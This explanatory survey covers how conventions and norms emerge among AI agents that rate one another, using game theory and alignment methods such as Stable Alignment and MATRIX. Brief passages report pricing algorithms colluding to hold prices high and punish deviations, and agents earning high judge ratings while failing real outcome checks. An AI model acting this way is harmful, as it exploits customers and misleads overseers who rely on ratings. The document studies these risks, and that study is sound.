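# Can norms learned from simulated social feedback settle on arbitrary or harmful conventions?

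## What is a convention, and when is one arbitrary, inefficient or harmful?

When AI agents rate one another's answers and each adjusts its behaviour to earn better ratings, the group may settle on a shared standard for a good answer. That standard may be sensible, but it may also result from chance in the first few rounds, serve the agents badly, or harm people who took no part in the rating.

Some methods of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) train models on simulated social feedback, meaning ratings, criticism, rewards or penalties that artificial agents give one another. The theory relevant to these methods is much older. In 1739 David Hume described two men who row a boat together without having made any promise to each other, and he thought that property, money and language arose in much the same way. Since the 1960s philosophers and economists have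 developed this idea using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Coordination games and conventions

In a coordination game, players gain by matching one another's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, which they like equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 if they don't, where a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values a result.

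A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing or what the player expects them to do. If you expect your friend to go to Luigi's, your best response is to go there too. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a state in which every player is making a best response, so nobody can gain by being the only one to change. The restaurant game has two equilibria, one where both players go to Luigi's and one where both go to Fabio's. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other, so which one the players reach depends on habit, an agreement or some feature that makes one restaurant stand out.

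The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on games like this, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes that account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to conform. The members have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. If all but one of them conform, each prefers that the last one conform too. There is also another regularity, incompatible with the first, that each would want the last member to follow if all the others did. Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

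Later writers have found the full definition too strict. Some reject the common-knowledge condition, and others, including Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf, drop the requirement that each member want the others to conform. Without these conditions, a convention is a regularity in a group that each member does best to follow as long as most others do, where another regularity would also have worked. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) similarly describes a convention as customary, expected and self-enforcing. The simpler definition is easier to apply to software because it does not require an agent to know what other agents know.

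The clause about another regularity makes conventions arbitrary, but the alternatives need not have been equally likely. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends partly on how likely a given solution was to emerge.

### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group maintains by rewarding those who follow it or penalising those who do not. Some conventions need no enforcement by the group. Richard Posner and Eric Rasmusen point out in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* that a driver on the wrong side of the road crashes into another car, so the violation itself brings the penalty. Other rules require people to give something up, so the group has to penalise offenders, for instance by shunning them.

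The standard model of the second situation is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Cristina Bicchieri (2006) uses in *The Rules We Live By*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). So the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

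Now suppose that cooperators penalise anyone who defects on them, and that the penalty costs the defector 2. Defecting on a cooperator now pays 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Against another defector, who penalises nobody, defecting still pays 1 and cooperating 0. So there are now two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. (The arithmetic leaves out what it costs to impose the penalty, which in practice is often something.)

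Bicchieri's account of norms is wider than this, because it makes sanctions optional. On her definition, a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people also need the threat of a penalty, while others comply because they find the expectation reasonable. Either way, the norm changes how the players rank the outcomes. Mutual cooperation rises from second to first, and cheating a cooperator falls from first to third, which again produces two equilibria. Because the preference is conditional, a player who finds that the others have stopped cooperating will go back to defecting.

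It is hard to say whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, has preferences and expectations of this kind. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, get round the difficulty by defining norms through group behaviour alone, with three tests that a researcher can run on any set of agents:

- See whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group.
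- Take away the agents' means of rewarding or penalising one another, and see whether the uniformity disappears.
- Run the whole system many times from similar starting conditions, and see whether different runs settle on different behaviour.

Their third test is stricter than anything in Lewis. An alternative that would be stable, but that no run ever reaches, does not count.

The third test also separates bad norms from other bad outcomes. Anagnou and Salge describe the race among trading firms to react to price changes faster than their rivals. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms push one another into this race, and they have no slower equilibrium to move to, because the first firm to invest in speed would undo any slowdown. Fixing this requires changing the rules of the market.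 A group can in principle move to a second equilibrium under its existing rules if one exists.

Conventions differ little from norms among agents that rate one another, because a low rating is both the result of failing to match the others and the penalty they impose for it.

### Four kinds of convention

A convention is an equilibrium if no member would do better by changing alone. This test doesn't measure whether the whole group would do better under a different convention, how members share the gains, or what happens to people outside the group. So a convention can be stable whether or not it is arbitrary, inefficient, unjust or harmful.

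Many norms last even though they are wasteful or discriminatory. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observes that the social pressure behind many forms of cooperation has also sustained duelling, blood feuds and foot binding. Such norms are a problem for any general theory that explains norms by the good they do, a tradition reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). That kind of explanation may well be right for some norms, such as sharecropping, in which a farm worker keeps part of the harvest. George Akerlof argued that sharecropping persists because it gives the worker more reason to work hard than a flat wage would.

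Some conventions are arbitrary but harmless. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and each country's choice depended on historical precedent. Some groups greet each other by bowing and others by shaking hands, and a visitor loses nothing by learning the local way.

A convention is **inefficient** if everyone in the group would be better off had they all adopted a different one. Posner and Rasmusen mention the English spelling of "though" and the layout of keyboards, which cannot evolve letter by letter because moving even one key disrupts anyone who types by touch. They call a society's situation a "norm trap" when it is stuck with a poor norm because changing it would be too burdensome. An inefficient convention may still not be worth changing. If relearning the keyboard would take typists more effort than a better layout would ever save them, they are right to keep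 the old one.

A convention is **unjust** when it benefits one group to another's disadvantage. Suppose dinner at Luigi's is now worth 2 to the first diner and 1 to the second, and these values are reversed at Fabio's. If they always go to Luigi's, neither gains by going elsewhere alone, but the second diner does worse every time. Tossing a coin before each dinner would give both an average of 1.5. But unlike anyone in the spelling case, the first diner would lose by the change and so has a reason to resist it.

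Sharecropping shows the same thing with more at stake. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages, discussed in Young's 1996 article. Almost everyone within a village used the same contract terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were alike. Each village's terms were to that extent arbitrary, but they also settled how the crop was divided between landowner and labourer, so the categories can overlap.

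A convention can harm people outside the group that follows it. The petrol stations in a small town, for example, might all keep their prices high and answer any cut with a deeper one, which benefits the stations at their customers' expense. Pricing algorithms learned to do something similar in a simulated market, in an experiment by Calvano and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss. The algorithms held prices above the competitive level and punished deviations with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

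*Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (Posner, 1996) reports a well-known hypothesis that close-knit groups develop efficient norms when their members are well informed and similarly endowed, provided that their cooperation does not harm others. The hypothesis needs the same condition when applied to agents that rate one another, because the people who will later rely on a model's answers are not among the raters. Their interests count only so far as the ratings happen to reflect them.

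### The payoff table for norms G and B

A small table can express these ideas in numbers. Agents meet in pairs, and each follows one of two norms, G or B. For example, agents following G admit doubt in their answers and give high ratings to others who do so, while agents following B always sound certain and give hedged answers a score of zero. Both kinds of agent give confident answers a middling score.

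| | Other agent follows G | Other agent follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent follows G** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent follows B** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent on the left, and the second is the other agent's.

If everyone follows G, each agent gets 5 per meeting, and one that switches alone to B gets 3. If everyone follows B, each gets 3, and one that switches alone to G gets 0. So all-G and all-B are both equilibria. In a group that has settled on B, an agent that starts admitting doubt loses 3 points per meeting, even though every agent would gain 2 if they all switched together.

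The payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Seumas Miller used this game to argue against Lewis's account of convention. A hare hunter does not care what the others hunt, so hunting hares fails Lewis's condition that each member prefer the others to conform. All-B fails it too, because a B player gets 3 from any partner. All-B is still a convention under the looser definition, since each agent does best to follow B as long as most others do.

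John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. All-G is payoff-dominant because each agent receives 5, compared with 3 in all-B, so all-B is inefficient. All-B is not unjust among the agents, because they all receive the same payoff.

Payoff dominance depends only on the players' payoffs, though. The same table could describe sellers, with G meaning keeping prices high and B meaning charging the competitive price, if a price war leaves a seller who undercuts a high-price rival no better off than under competition. All-G is still the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but customers are worse off than in all-B.

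An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the safer one when players are unsure what others will do. In a symmetric game with two choices, this means its action is the best response when half the others choose each action. In that case, following G gives an average payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 and following B gives 3, so all-B is risk-dominant. More generally, if a share *p* of the others follow G, the average payoff is 5*p* from G and 3 from B, so G is better only when *p* is above 60 per cent. At exactly 60 per cent the payoffs are equal, but a small change in *p* makes one choice better, so the balance does not last.

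Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in a game of this kind. By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind and used risk dominance as the test instead. Both positions concern what well-informed players ought to choose. A population that learns by trial and error may behave differently. Researchers usually study it by looking for its stochastically stable states, those in which it still spends a non-vanishing share of its time as random mistakes become very rare.

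## How do alignment methods draw values from interaction between agents?

The payoff table for norms G and B took the agents' ratings of one another as given. In a real training method, the designers decide which agents give ratings, what those agents look for and how their ratings change the model.

Developers usually align models without using a society of agents. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant practice behind systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the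 second scores highly.

### Why learn values socially?

Human ratings are expensive, and they may become less reliable. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* that people find it harder to judge a model's answers as its abilities approach or pass their own. Their survey covers methods that need little human labour, such as training on another model's answers or scores. They list social interaction as a kind of feedback from the environment, an area they thought urgently needed more work.

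In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that people learn by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting, while language models train in isolation and therefore often fall back on stock refusals.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the target of RLHF, which developers usually describe as human preferences, rather than to its cost. Preferences change over time, vary with the setting and partly come from the norms around a person. They also don't settle what a system ought to do. For example, even if most users said they would enjoy a model that could write out copyrighted short stories, the copyright holders would still have grounds to object.

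Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with the norms appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, who respects the user's autonomy and refuses to help harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works roughly like this, because the people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

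Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. Where real negotiation is impractical, designers could work out what those people would agree to. The researchers do not want systems to absorb whatever norms a society has, since many social norms are oppressive and can turn people's preferences against their own interests. They argue for making norms the aim of alignment, but they don't show that agents rating one another would arrive at the right ones.

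Aydin and colleagues want to teach a model values during pre-training by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I" who talks with teachers, friends and relatives. In one sample, a grandfather tells the narrator that people will repay kindness with kindness, and the narrator agrees. They expect values learned alongside knowledge and skills to be harder to remove, but they present the idea as a sketch and report no experiment. The conversations are scripted, so nobody in them reacts to what the model does. An existing model would probably write them, and that model's values would come from ordinary post-training.

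Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, also call alignment a social process, though mainly as a warning. They imagine AI agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company organising medical aid after an earthquake. All the agents want the aid to arrive, but each government prefers to help its own citizens first and the company wants to keep costs down. Individually well-behaved agents could still produce a bad result together. Drawing mostly on research into human groups, they warn of groupthink, in which members conform to one individual's values, and of shared conventions that conflict with human goals. They call for simulations that measure these problems.

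Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that when a system learns values from behaviour and feedback, designers don't have to write a complete set of ethical rules in advance, but the system can pick up biases from its data and its morals may not be robust. In all the methods below, designers still write something down, whether a rating instruction, a prompt or a list of possible rules.

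### Stable Alignment

Liu and colleagues built three simulated societies to produce data for a training method they called Stable Alignment. In each society, they placed 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent was a language model with a memory of its past answers. The societies ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. These models are now obsolete, but the design is still a clear example of simulated social feedback.

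The agents discussed 9,662 controversial or risky questions from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had assembled for RLHF. One example of such a question is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. Each interaction had four steps:

1. An agent received a question, looked up its answer to the most similar earlier question, and drafted a new answer consistent with the old one.
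2. A selection of the other agents read the draft, rated it from 1 to 7 and explained their ratings.
3. The first agent revised its draft in response and stored the new version in its memory, where it would constrain later answers.
4. Observer agents, which ran on ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model and had no memory, rated the answer before and after the revision.

Raters scored each answer separately for how well it matched "shared social values" and for engagement, meaning how much the rater would like to keep talking to the agent. The instructions described a well-aligned answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. So the agents applied the researchers' standard, although they had to interpret it for each question. A hidden rule in the simulation also gave agents an incentive to refine their answers from round to round. Liu and colleagues note that other designers could change this rule for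 other purposes.

The simulation ended when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings stopped rising. For example, if average alignment rose from 5 to 6 while engagement fell from 4 to 3, the product would drop from 20 to 18, so the change would not count as progress. Liu and colleagues call the end point Pareto optimality, economists' term for a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Their stopping rule, however, depends only on how raters scored the answers.

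Liu and colleagues report building 169,000 training samples from these interactions (their appendix gives about 42,000 for the first release of the data and 93,800 for the second). They used the samples to train a model in three stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate highly rated answers and avoid poorly rated ones. In the second, it learned to write criticism like the agents'. In the third, it learned to reply with a good answer when the prompt included a bad one.

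The imitation and final stages used a contrastive loss. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Let *J*(*i*) be the ordinary loss for answer *i*, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that answer, and let *r*(*i*) be its rating. For a small batch of answers to the same question, the total loss is

*J*(best) + λ × Σ max{ *J*(best) − *J*(*i*) + [*r*(best) − *r*(*i*)] × *M*, 0 }

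where "best" is the highest-rated answer, the sum covers all the others, and *M* and λ are constants. The first term teaches the model to produce the best answer. The rest is a penalty that applies whenever a worse answer is still too likely, and the required gap grows with the difference in ratings.

Suppose *M* is 0.1, the best answer is rated 7 and another is rated 3. The required gap is then (7 − 3) × 0.1 = 0.4. If the ordinary losses are 1.0 for the best answer and 1.2 for the other, the gap is 0.2, and the penalty is the remaining 0.2 before multiplying by λ. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches 0.4. An answer rated 6 would need a gap of only 0.1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and used four answers per batch.

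They trained a version of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, and compared it with models trained by other methods on the same simulated data. Human raters scored the first two tests below from 1 to 10. The other tests measure the share of correct choices.

| Test | Fine-tuning on good answers only | Best rival method | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness test | 6.31 | 6.54 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
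| Same test with a bad answer added to the prompt | 3.49 | 6.24 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
| Moral Stories | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MIC (moral rules of thumb) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ETHICS (duties) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Stable Alignment outscored the other methods on every test, by the widest margin when the prompt contained a bad answer. But the last stage of its training trains the model on exactly that task. Without that stage, its score on that test falls from 8.23 to 6.59, not far above the 6.24 of the next best method.

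The rival methods used the same simulated data, so the table mostly compares ways of training on social feedback. It is weaker evidence on whether social feedback is better than another source of data. Liu and colleagues do report that data from interacting agents led to faster learning and better alignment than data from agents without memories, which is more direct evidence for the simulation.

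The agents also had values before the simulations began. Models that had already been through alignment training reached higher ratings in fewer interactions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements, and that they treat norms as fixed in their simulated society. LLaMA 7B learned from a record of other models' interactions and took no part in the simulation itself.

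### MATRIX

In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid this dependence on models that others had already aligned. A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the characters. In their system, MATRIX, one unaligned model plays everyone affected by its answer and so supplies its own social feedback.

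In the cash register example, a model using MATRIX first drafts an answer, which might be instructions for the theft. It then invents a scene, perhaps with a thief, a cashier, a shop owner and the register as characters. The thief carries out the draft answer step by step while the other characters react. The same model acts as a moderator, which rejects impossible actions, decides which characters can notice each event and comments on any potential harm. The scene ends when no character has anything more to do, or when the thief's next action no longer makes sense.

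The moderator then summarises the scene, and the model uses the summary to criticise its draft and write a better answer. Running a scene for every question would be slow, so Pang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the improved answers and the simulated dialogues so that it can give such answers directly.

The model learns to reproduce its revised text, and no character awards points. Pang and colleagues say that MATRIX activates what the model learned about social norms in pre-training rather than creating new knowledge. That seems right, and it limits the method. If the model hasn't learned that an action would hurt someone, the character it generates for that person may not object.

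Pang and colleagues compare MATRIX with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises its own answers against a constitution (a written list of rules). They argue that a simulated scene produces criticism more specific to the question than a general rule can. In 875 human ratings, their relatively small 13-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4 on alignment with human values. The raters judged individual answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if many such models corrected one another over time.

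### Learning norms by watching others

People also learn rules without anyone commenting on their behaviour. A newcomer who sees everyone take off their shoes at the door will probably do the same. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built agents that learn this way. The agents are planning programs, not language models, and they live in a small simulated world where they collect apples, clean a polluted river and have their own territories.

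Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests, even though it doesn't yet know the rules. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. When another agent does something that costs it apples for no obvious reason, the learner becomes more confident in any rule that would explain the action. The update follows Bayes' theorem:

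P(rule, given the action) ∝ P(action, given the rule) × P(rule)

Suppose the learner gives a 5 per cent chance to a rule against picking apples where few are left. It then sees another agent walk past such an apple, which is four times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 per cent. After five similar observations the probability is about 98 per cent. (The likelihoods here are invented. The real agents calculate them by working out how a self-interested agent would plan with and without the rule.)

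In one experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 time steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. The learner had a large advantage because it started with a list of candidate rules and a good model of the environment. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For instance, it sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. No agent ever did so because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty.

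Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also started groups of three agents with no rules. Each agent tried out rules that it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that the rules were real, until the group agreed. Many of the rules they settled on were "silly", meaning they served no purpose. The agents never punish one another. Instead, the researchers gave each agent a built-in penalty for breaking rules it believes in, which they think helped the useless rules survive. They expect that agents that are more strategic about which rules they obey would settle on better ones.

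Language models seem to be much worse at learning by observation. *NormGym* (2026) tests them in communities with unfamiliar norms and finds that the models learn from their own violations but not from seeing others follow or break the norms. Training them to predict which actions a community permits helped somewhat with norms in general but did little to help them learn from others' behaviour.

### Training on conversations since 2025

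More recent methods often turn the ratings into rewards for reinforcement learning. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes a panel of models that can process both images and text. Each model answers questions about pictures, and the others score its answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. These scores become training rewards. The researchers write the grading instructions, but each judge relies entirely on its own knowledge of what makes a good answer. Because the models judge each other, this method is closer than Stable Alignment to a population whose members adapt to one another.

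*Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains agents for social conversations, such as negotiations, using ratings from outside the conversation. It builds on SOTOPIA, a set of role-playing scenarios in which a separate language model judges each agent on criteria such as whether it achieved its goal and how believable it was. Sotopia-RL and a 2026 method called SAVOIR divide the judge's ratings among the remarks in a conversation, so that an agent can learn which ones helped (Kang, Wang and colleagues, *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, 2026).

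Kang and colleagues doubt that a good rating means a good outcome. In one of the 180 scenarios they wrote, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo might cheerfully offer to give the pitch himself, which may sound supportive but is useless if Maya can attend and only wants him to check her slides. After each conversation, both agents separately record what they agreed. A program checks that the records match and that the plan suits both people, and a language model checks that the conversation supports it.

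Across thirteen language models, 36 per cent of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the agent's goal failed these checks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash for achieving goals (9.61 against 9.54) but passed 52 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83 per cent for Gemini.

They then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on these checks. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, and no plan is right in both. After each turn, the training program prompts the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and tests that plan in both versions. The agent earns credit for turns after which its plans fit the versions they were made for, so it can't succeed by making the same pleasant offer every time. The model's success rate rose from 20.4 to 28.3 per cent. GRPO, a standard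 reinforcement-learning method, reached 26.3 per cent with the same number of training conversations, or 5 fewer tasks out of 240.

In this experiment, neither the agent's conversation partner nor the judge learned. Kang and colleagues therefore show how one agent can adapt to a fixed social world. The theory of conventions applies most directly to a different case, a group in which everyone's standards can change.

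As of late 2026, newer work on social agents uses reinforcement learning on scored or checked conversations, while the post-training that Aydin and colleagues described in 2025 remains the general approach to alignment. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Who gives the feedback | What earns a reward | Do the raters also learn? | Where outside human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
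| Stable Alignment | Other agents, and observers running on GPT-3.5 | High ratings for alignment and engagement | Other agents change only through their memories; observers do not learn | Choice of questions, rating instructions, and the raters' earlier training |
| MATRIX | The model itself, playing every role | No score; the model learns to copy its revised answers | The critic is the model in training, but it stays fixed while it produces the data | Human writing used in pre-training, and the researchers' prompts |
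| Bayesian norm learning | Nobody; agents watch one another | Apples, minus a built-in cost for breaking rules the agent believes in | There are no raters, but in the group experiments every agent learns from the others | List of possible rules, and the cost of breaking them |
| Panel of vision-language models | Other models on the panel | High scores on five qualities | Yes | Grading instructions, and the models' earlier training |
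| *Sotopia-RL* | A separate language-model judge | High ratings, divided among an agent's remarks | No | Choice of scenarios and of qualities to rate |
| Training on checked outcomes | A program and a language-model judge | A plan that suits both people and that the conversation supports | No | Rules for an acceptable plan in each scenario |

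## Which convention does social learning select in the long run?

A group whose members adjust to one another can settle on either norm in the G and B table. Economists first worked out which one it will follow most of the time in 1993, in H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* and a similar model by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. In both models, agents follow simple rules and sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are rare enough, the group follows B nearly all the time, even though every agent would earn more under G. Later researchers found that this result depends on how mistakes arise, how agents learn and whether they can choose whom to meet.

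### Learning from what others do

Young calls his learning process adaptive play. Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, describes it in steps like these:

1. Chance pairs up agents to play the game.
2. Each agent looks at a random sample of what others did in the recent past.
3. It assumes that its partner will behave like the sample, and plays the best response.
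4. With a small probability, it makes an error and picks an option at random instead.

An agent doesn't need to know what the others want or how they think. Suppose it samples five past choices and four were G. It expects ⅘ × 5 = 4 points from G and 3 from B, so it plays G. If only two were G, it expects 2 points from G and plays B.

In the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, agents respond to what the whole group is doing now, not to a sample of the past. Only some agents get a chance to change in each round. The calculations below use the version in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of this literature. In that version, an agent with the chance to change switches if the other option would have a higher average payoff against the rest of the group. An error means playing the option with the lower average payoff. It might be a slip, an experiment or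 the choice of a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom.

Without errors, the starting point and chance decide the outcome. In a group of ten, an agent does best to play G if at least six of the other nine do. With six, G yields 6/9 × 5, or about 3.3; with five, it yields about 2.8, and B is better. So a group that starts with seven or more G-players moves to all-G, and a group with five or fewer moves to all-B. With exactly six, the result depends on who changes first, because each G-player sees five others playing G and does better by switching to B, while each B-player sees six and does better by switching to G.

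Suppose the ten agents each toss a coin for their first choice and then change one at a time in random order. They settle permanently in all-G about 25 per cent of the time and in all-B about 75 per cent.

### The tipping share

Errors make every convention temporary, because enough agents may eventually err at once to carry the group from one convention to the other. In the long run, the share of time the group spends in each state approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the group started. As errors become very rare, this share shrinks toward zero for every state except the stochastically stable ones.

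To find the stochastically stable state, count the errors needed to leave each convention. Write u(X,Y) for the payoff from playing X against Y, and let *p* be the share of others who play G. G and B pay the same when

*p* × u(G,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(G,B) = *p* × u(B,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(B,B)

Solving for *p* gives the tipping share for G, the fraction of the group that must play G before the rest do best to follow:

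*p*\* = [u(B,B) − u(G,B)] / ([u(G,G) − u(B,G)] + [u(B,B) − u(G,B)])

The numerator is what an agent loses by playing G while everyone else plays B, which in the table is 3 − 0 = 3. The denominator adds to this what an agent loses by playing B while everyone else plays G, which is 5 − 3 = 2. The tipping share is therefore 3 / (2 + 3) = 3/5, the same 60 per cent as before.

In a large group, about 60 per cent of the agents must err to move it out of all-B, but only about 40 per cent must err to move it out of all-G. In a group of ten, that means six errors to leave all-B and four to leave all-G. At an error rate of 5 per cent, six particular agents all err in the same round with probability 0.05⁶, and four do so with probability 0.05⁴, which is 1/0.05² = 400 times as likely. Ignoring counting factors, the group therefore spends about 400 times as long in all-B as in all-G. One of these factors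 cancels out, because there are 210 ways to choose six agents out of ten and also 210 ways to choose four. At an error rate of 1 per cent the ratio is 10,000 to 1, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so all-B is the only stochastically stable state.

B lasts longer because a player who deviates from it alone loses more, not because errors are biased towards it. In a symmetric game with two choices, the convention with the larger loss from deviating alone is always the risk-dominant one, so in a large enough group these models select the risk-dominant convention whether or not it is efficient.

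The formula doesn't include a comparison of u(G,G) with u(B,B), the payoffs that determine which convention is better for the group. Suppose every agent received an extra 100 points whenever its partner played G. Each agent would then get 105 points in all-G and still get 3 in all-B. But an agent's own choice wouldn't affect whether it got the bonus, because it doesn't affect what its partner plays. The tipping share would therefore still be 3/5, and the group would still spend most of its time in all-B.

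### How long does it take?

A group may take a very long time to reach its stochastically stable state. The table shows the average number of rounds before enough agents err in the same round, if each agent has a 5 per cent chance of erring in any round.

| Group size | Errors to leave all-G | Average wait (rounds) | Errors to leave all-B | Average wait (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 6 | 360,000 |
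| 20 | 8 | 350,000 | 12 | 50 billion |
| 50 | 20 | 10¹³ | 30 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 40 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 6 × 10⁵⁰ |

The waits are shorter if agents are slow to correct their errors, because the errors can then build up over several rounds. But a group of 100 that begins in all-G will, in practice, stay there. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines behaviour in large groups where anyone may meet anyone.

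The tipping share still matters in such groups because it determines which convention each starting split leads to. If 100 agents choose their first action by coin toss, they reach all-G only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ten agents. The larger group reaches it less often because chance rarely takes it far from an even split, and an even split leads to B.

The wait is much shorter when agents interact only with their neighbours. In one of Ellison's models, the agents stand in a circle. Suppose each interacts only with the agent on either side. Because B is risk-dominant, an agent does best to play B if at least one neighbour plays it. If one agent in an all-G circle switches to B by mistake, its neighbours therefore do best to switch too. The first agent may switch back before they act, but if a neighbour switches first, the two B-players each have a reason to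 keep playing B, and B can spread around the whole circle.

Leaving all-G therefore takes one error, however large the circle is. Leaving all-B takes at least one error for every two agents, because any two adjacent agents who still play B will keep playing it and lead the others to switch back. When each agent has *k* neighbours on either side and errors occur at a low rate ε, the expected wait for B grows in proportion to 1/ε^*k*, regardless of the number of agents. When everyone meets everyone, the exponent is about 40 per cent of the group's size.

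On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a patch of B-players grows only when further errors at its edge bring in new agents, one or two at a time. The expected wait is proportional to 1/ε² and again doesn't depend on group size.

Ellison therefore expected long-run forces to matter more, and history less, in groups with small neighbourhoods. This benefits the group only if the risk-dominant convention is also a good one. In the G and B game, the risk-dominant convention is inefficient, and local interaction brings it about sooner.

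### Does it matter how errors arise?

Both 1993 models assume that agents err equally often whatever the group is doing. The main objection to these models, from Bergin and Lipman's *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), is that if errors are experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well. Agents in all-G already get the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to try anything else, whereas agents in all-B might hope to find something better.

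Bergin and Lipman use a game with different payoffs but the same tipping share of 3/5, so their result also applies to the G and B table. Suppose agents err at a rate of ε when the group is in all-B or heading there, but at a rate of ε² when it is in all-G or heading there. If ε is 5 per cent, ε² is 0.25 per cent. Leaving all-B still takes six errors, with a probability of 0.05⁶. Leaving all-G takes four errors at the lower rate, with a probability of 0.0025⁴, or 0.05⁸. The ratio is again 400 to 1, but now in favour of G. More generally, if the error rate near all-G is ε to the power *a*, a large group selects G whenever *a* is greater than 3/2.

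They also prove a much more general result. Choosing a suitable error rate for each state can bring the group as close as one likes to any mix of the conventions that would be stable without errors, such as 30 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. These error rates can all be arbitrarily small. Rare errors select one convention only because the modeller has restricted how the error rates vary.

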